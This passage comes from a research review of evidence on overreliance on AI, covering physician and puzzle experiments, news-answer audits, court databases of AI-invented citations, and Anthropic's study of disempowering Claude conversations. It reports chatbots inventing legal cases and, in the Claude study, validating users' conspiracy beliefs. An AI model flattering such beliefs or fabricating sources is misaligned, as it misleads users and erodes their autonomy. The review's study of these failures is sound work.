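The scores are averages over all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If those errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice the reported average, or roughly 28 points on the reasoning score. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians consulted the advice, which was optional. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

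*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did make that comparison, in an experiment with 46 physicians that used a language model's ordinary output. Accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the model's help. The physicians also rated whether the model's cited sources supported its answers. When their own first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched 34% of the time without a supporting source and 77% of the time with one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a supporting source and 35% with one.

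The common advice to ask a chatbot for sources may therefore increase overreliance as well as useful reliance. But the wrong answers with apparent support may also have been more plausible, so the citations may explain only part of the difference.

### Faulty advice to the public

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, recruited through a university laboratory and online. The participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one classic puzzle of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five.

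In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random. People who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty.

Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers (overreliance) and rejected 7.3% of its right ones (underreliance). Across all the puzzles where the chatbot was faulty, including those where participants didn't open the chat, they followed wrong advice on about 42%.

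Even the 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without help. A better estimate of the harm is that people with the chatbot were about 14 points less accurate than people who worked alone. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. The accuracy figures show that people adopted the answers, but not how much they thought about them first. Someone might reasonably defer to a chatbot that has usually been right, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring is not always irrational.

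Their results help answer whether stated trust predicts behaviour, a question that surveys leave open. Participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. However, they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced the trust they reported.

The experiments give little support to the framework's expectation that people rely too much on AI when they are short of time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of the faulty advice they consulted, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit, though time pressure lowered accuracy in general. In the pathology experiment, experts abandoned correct judgements at about the same rate with and without time pressure, although their estimates were less accurate under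 pressure. Shaw and Nave's third experiment added payment for correct answers and feedback after each answer, which may have reduced the effect of faulty advice but did not remove it.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer any question. Those with access to AI advice were less willing to decline, even when the advice was wrong. One of the experiments, with 310 people in the United States, used six questions and pre-recorded AI responses. A person who would otherwise have admitted ignorance may instead state a falsehood with confidence. A study that counted only accepted and rejected answers, without letting people decline, would miss this change.

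### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of 981 people, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The trial came closer to examining people's sense of self than experiments with puzzles or diagnoses, which reveal little about it. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT, again running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

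The regression coefficients in the table estimate the difference in each outcome after four weeks, controlling for starting levels and time spent chatting. A dash means that Fang and colleagues do not highlight an effect.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal topics vs free choice | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
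| Socialising with people (0–5) | – | +0.03 (not significant) | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The differences between groups were small. Loneliness at the start of the study, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.77, so people already differed far more than the type of voice could explain. The apparent advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer each day.

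The figures for daily use look more worrying, but they are correlations, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Lonely people may have talked more. The type of chatbot also influenced how long people used it, from 4.35 minutes a day for text to 6.16 for the engaging voice. The analysis adjusts for time, so its estimate for the engaging voice leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking.

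Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than using none. Across all groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, possibly because of holidays or the season. The first measurement of emotional dependence came after a week of use, too late to capture any effect of the first few days.

The framework does not define "sense of self", so these outcomes are only proxies for it. Emotional dependence covers distress at separation from the chatbot and feeling a need for it, while problematic use covers compulsive use with bad consequences. Both are plausible signs that a person has lost some autonomy. Loneliness and socialising describe a person's relationships, and someone can be lonely and fully autonomous. None of the four scales measures how people see themselves, whether their opinions still feel like their own, or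 what they hold back because a company keeps a record. The share of physicians who kept a correct answer despite wrong advice might be a better measure of autonomy in judgement, although it was designed to study reliance.

### Short exposure, artificial tasks and older models

Four weeks is a long time for an experiment, but still short for studying habits. Most of the other tests gave people a single session with AI, so they cannot show whether users learn to spot its mistakes or gradually stop looking for them. Records of systems in use can cover longer periods, but causes are harder to establish without random assignment.

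The tasks also differ from ordinary use. A physician working from a written case cannot examine the patient or ask a colleague, and a wrong diagnosis harms nobody. Shaw and Nave made the chatbot wrong about half of the time, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases. Users of a system that is wrong once in a hundred answers will see fewer errors but may be less prepared for them. Neither experiment can show whether they would accept a larger or smaller share of those errors.

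Qazi and colleagues, Shaw and Nave, and Fang and colleagues all used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Becoming outdated is a worse problem for studies of synthetic media, because a better generator can make their accuracy figures obsolete. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection "a moving target" for this reason. Its test images came from GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, two of the leading systems when the researchers made the images.

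## Records of AI systems in use

Records of ordinary use include audits of chatbots on the market, court decisions about AI-written filings, and logs of people's conversations with AI. The conclusions each record can support depend heavily on how its compilers collected the cases.

### Audits of chatbots' answers about news

Whether people trust AI-generated news too much depends on how often it is wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, studied this with the BBC. For its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

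The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025. They all used the same 30 questions, which were based on what audiences had searched for and included how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block chatbots lifted the block. The journalists rated each answer without knowing which chatbot had written it. They assessed its accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added opinions.

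They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

The 45% is therefore not a rate of factual errors, as Gemini's results show. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice as many as any other chatbot, mainly because 72% had a sourcing problem. But it had the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracies, at 14%, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. It did worse than the others on quotations, with significant problems in 59 of the 290 answers that contained them.

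The audit has a clear denominator, but it counts each of its 30 questions equally, however often people ask them, so the total depends on the mix of questions. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

The audit also lacks a comparison group, such as newspaper articles or search results rated by the same criteria, although the EBU accepts that all media organisations sometimes make such errors. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and want regulators to act, so a blind comparison with their own articles would have made the result more convincing.

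The audit involved no readers, so it measures trustworthiness and not trust or reliance. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. A chatbot's mistake could therefore damage trust in a newspaper that had reported the story correctly. The survey question was hypothetical, however, and people may react differently in practice.

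The share of chatbot answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's first audit, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second, counting only answers the BBC collected. Studies from 2026 tested newer models but used different methods, so they do not show whether this improvement continued.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. Four answered more than 90% correctly, while GPT-5 scored 85%. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average.

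Suzgun and colleagues also used questions with a false premise, the kind of test the framework proposes for overreliance. They changed a fact in the question, as a user might when misremembering a story. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false premise 64% of the time. To estimate the risk to the public from these results, researchers would need to know how often users' questions contain such mistakes.

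Other results look much worse. In a Forum AI study described in Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. As in the EBU audit, the figure for several criteria combined is much higher than the figure for factual errors alone.

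Different scoring rules can lead to opposite results. The EBU treats an answer with no sources as having a significant sourcing issue. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news answers, leaves such answers out of its source-quality score and does not yet deduct points for invented sources. A chatbot that stopped citing its weakest sources could therefore improve its *NewsBench* score while doing worse by the EBU's standard.

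### Invented citations in court filings

Court records show people acting on the kinds of errors that audits find in chatbots. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began a database of similar decisions in April 2025. He had collected 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

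Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An accusation by the opposing side is not enough. As an exception, he also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations, but some concern false quotations or misrepresented cases.

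Nearly every entry in the database is an example of overreliance, since somebody submitted a wrong output to a court. But the database cannot be used to calculate a rate of overreliance, because it contains only the errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and not the invented cases that lawyers deleted before filing.

The database could be missing a very large number of errors. Even specialised legal research tools that look up real documents hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to research cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work, according to an industry survey reported in Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). The 2,334 cases recorded worldwide are few compared with that much use. Either people catch most of the errors or courts miss many of them, and the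 database cannot show which.

Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the systems have become more trustworthy, but people may not be checking them more carefully, since a model that invents half as many cases would halve the count even if its users never looked anything up.

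Delays in finding cases may also explain some of the fall. In late December 2025 the database held 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It has since grown by 1,622, but the four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390. More than 200 of the additions therefore seem to be older cases that Charlotin found late, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably also rise as he finds more.

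Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate UK list, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) writes that he had expected better technology to solve the problem by now. His list includes suspected and disputed cases, so its total is not comparable with Charlotin's UK count.

People without a lawyer account for 64% of Lee's entries, and lawyers or their firms for 18%. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that the figures do not establish how often each group makes mistakes, so they do not show that lawyers are more careful. Calculating those rates would require knowing how many filings each group made with AI. A comparison with the years before chatbots would also help, because people filed wrong citations then too, and Charlotin does not track fake citations in general.

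Charlotin lists each court's response, which is often only a warning. One lawyer in Colorado had to pay $28,000 in fines and costs, and a German court cut an expert's fee to zero. The entries rarely show whether a client lost a case because of the error, or whether the person used AI differently afterwards. At least one person repeated the error. A plaintiff in Indiana got permission to file an index verifying the case law, but the index contained more hallucinations.

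### Conversations with Claude

Courts don't review what people ask a chatbot about personal matters such as their marriage, so a researcher needs access to the company's logs to study these conversations on a large scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

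The study comes closer to measuring autonomy and sense of self than most do. Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Deferring to a chatbot counts only if it leads to one of these results. Under this definition, people lose autonomy if they send a breakup message written by a chatbot and later feel that someone else wrote it, but not if they let a chatbot choose a train.

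A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: distorted beliefs, delegated value judgements and delegated actions.
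3. Where a risk was moderate or severe, the larger model looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief.
4. The model summarised groups of similar conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading raw chats.

Of the three severe risks, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In these conversations Claude might, for example, confirm a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Users asked for validation, received it and built on it more often than Claude invented the story itself, which it seldom did.

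Risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% in software development. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, so an average across all uses understates the risk in topics such as relationships and lifestyle.

The researchers found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. Most people who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so asking them about harm would not have helped.

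Rare events are also hard for a classifier to count. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a one-level error can turn "moderate" into "severe". If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, about 500 of the 1,140 cases would be false alarms. The first filter also missed around a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the count too low.

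Unlike the court database, this study gives a rate, but per conversation rather than per person. One user in crisis might account for dozens of the severe cases, or each might come from a different person. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether Claude takes sides in quarrels or tells people to leave their partners more often than friends do, or with worse results. A randomised trial can compare versions of a chatbot, but one with about a thousand people would include few, if any, events this rare.

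Sharma and colleagues also examined user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially after May 2025. The kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Satisfaction could therefore rise while autonomy falls, which is a problem for the framework's suggestion to survey consumers about their satisfaction and for developers who train models on users' ratings.

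For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues analysed single conversations and did not follow individuals over time, so they could not see whether someone recovered or became more dependent. Following people would show this, but it would require a more intrusive record of their lives. Even this careful design required a company to hold intimate conversations and let software rate users' vulnerability. The study did not examine whether knowing this changes what people are willing to type, although that question is central to the framework's idea of privacy as self-governance.

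### Which social impact evaluations get published

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used the framework to review 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

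These scores don't cover trustworthiness and autonomy because Reuel and colleagues assessed the seven base-system categories and declared the people-and-society level out of scope. They reasoned that effects such as those on trust depend on how someone deploys a model, while the base-system categories are within a developer's control and can often be assessed without a particular application in mind. They add that evaluating a deployed system requires knowledge of its context that the model's developer often lacks.

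The privacy scores are the easiest to misread because they cover memorised training data and leaks of personal information, not how losing privacy affects people. The review also doesn't show that nobody evaluates trust or autonomy. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside evaluations under the seven categories, so their search would have missed an audit of news answers or a study of users who depend on AI.

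Their interviews with ten representatives of model developers may be more relevant. One said that developers often run evaluations only if these help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. If so, developers have little reason to look for overreliance, especially when users like the conversations that put their autonomy at risk. This is an inference, because the review did not cover such evaluations.

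### Whether lists of impacts mislead evaluators

In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (2024), Berman and colleagues object to evaluating social impact from a list of categories. They argue that evaluators need an account of how harm arises between a system, its users and the society around them, which such lists rarely supply. A list can then lead evaluators to focus on what they can test in the model alone, while the harm depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and with how much power.

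A legal citation invented by a model does little harm if a law student checks it, but the same citation can do serious harm to a tenant who faces eviction without a lawyer. A test of the model would record the same error in both situations. To explain the difference in harm, an evaluator has to know about deadlines, legal fees and access to legal databases.

Solaiman and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, because they place trust and autonomy at the level that depends on social context and want every category to count equally. They also describe some ways harm arises, such as repeated exposure to a false claim, but they say much less about how autonomy is harmed.

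The scope Reuel and colleagues chose gives the objection some support. Their large review, which had Solaiman and Talat among its advisers, covered only the half of the framework that suits tests of a model, leaving out the half that requires studying people. They made an exception for bias, which they describe as dependent on context but still worth measuring in a model as a rough guide. They could have made a similar exception for false-premise questions, which evaluators can put to a model without studying users. They call for future research linking the properties of base systems to effects on society, which is close to the model of harm that Berman and colleagues find missing.

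But the review does not show that the framework caused this choice. Reuel and colleagues wanted to know what the makers of general-purpose models disclose, and a developer can't report how readers in a particular country will react to a product someone else has not yet built. Researchers with the same question and no framework might have ignored trust altogether. Because the framework names the category, anyone reading the review can at least see what it left out.

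The records of use are the stronger evidence for Berman and colleagues' argument. The EBU, Charlotin and Sharma's team each started with a particular activity and a fairly clear idea of what could go wrong. Their results also illustrate Berman and colleagues' point that different impacts have no common scale. No formula can combine 45% of news answers, 2,334 court cases and 0.076% of conversations into a score for trustworthiness and autonomy. Evaluators can use the framework as a reminder to look at all three areas, but they still have to work out how a wrong or flattering answer leads to harm in each one.
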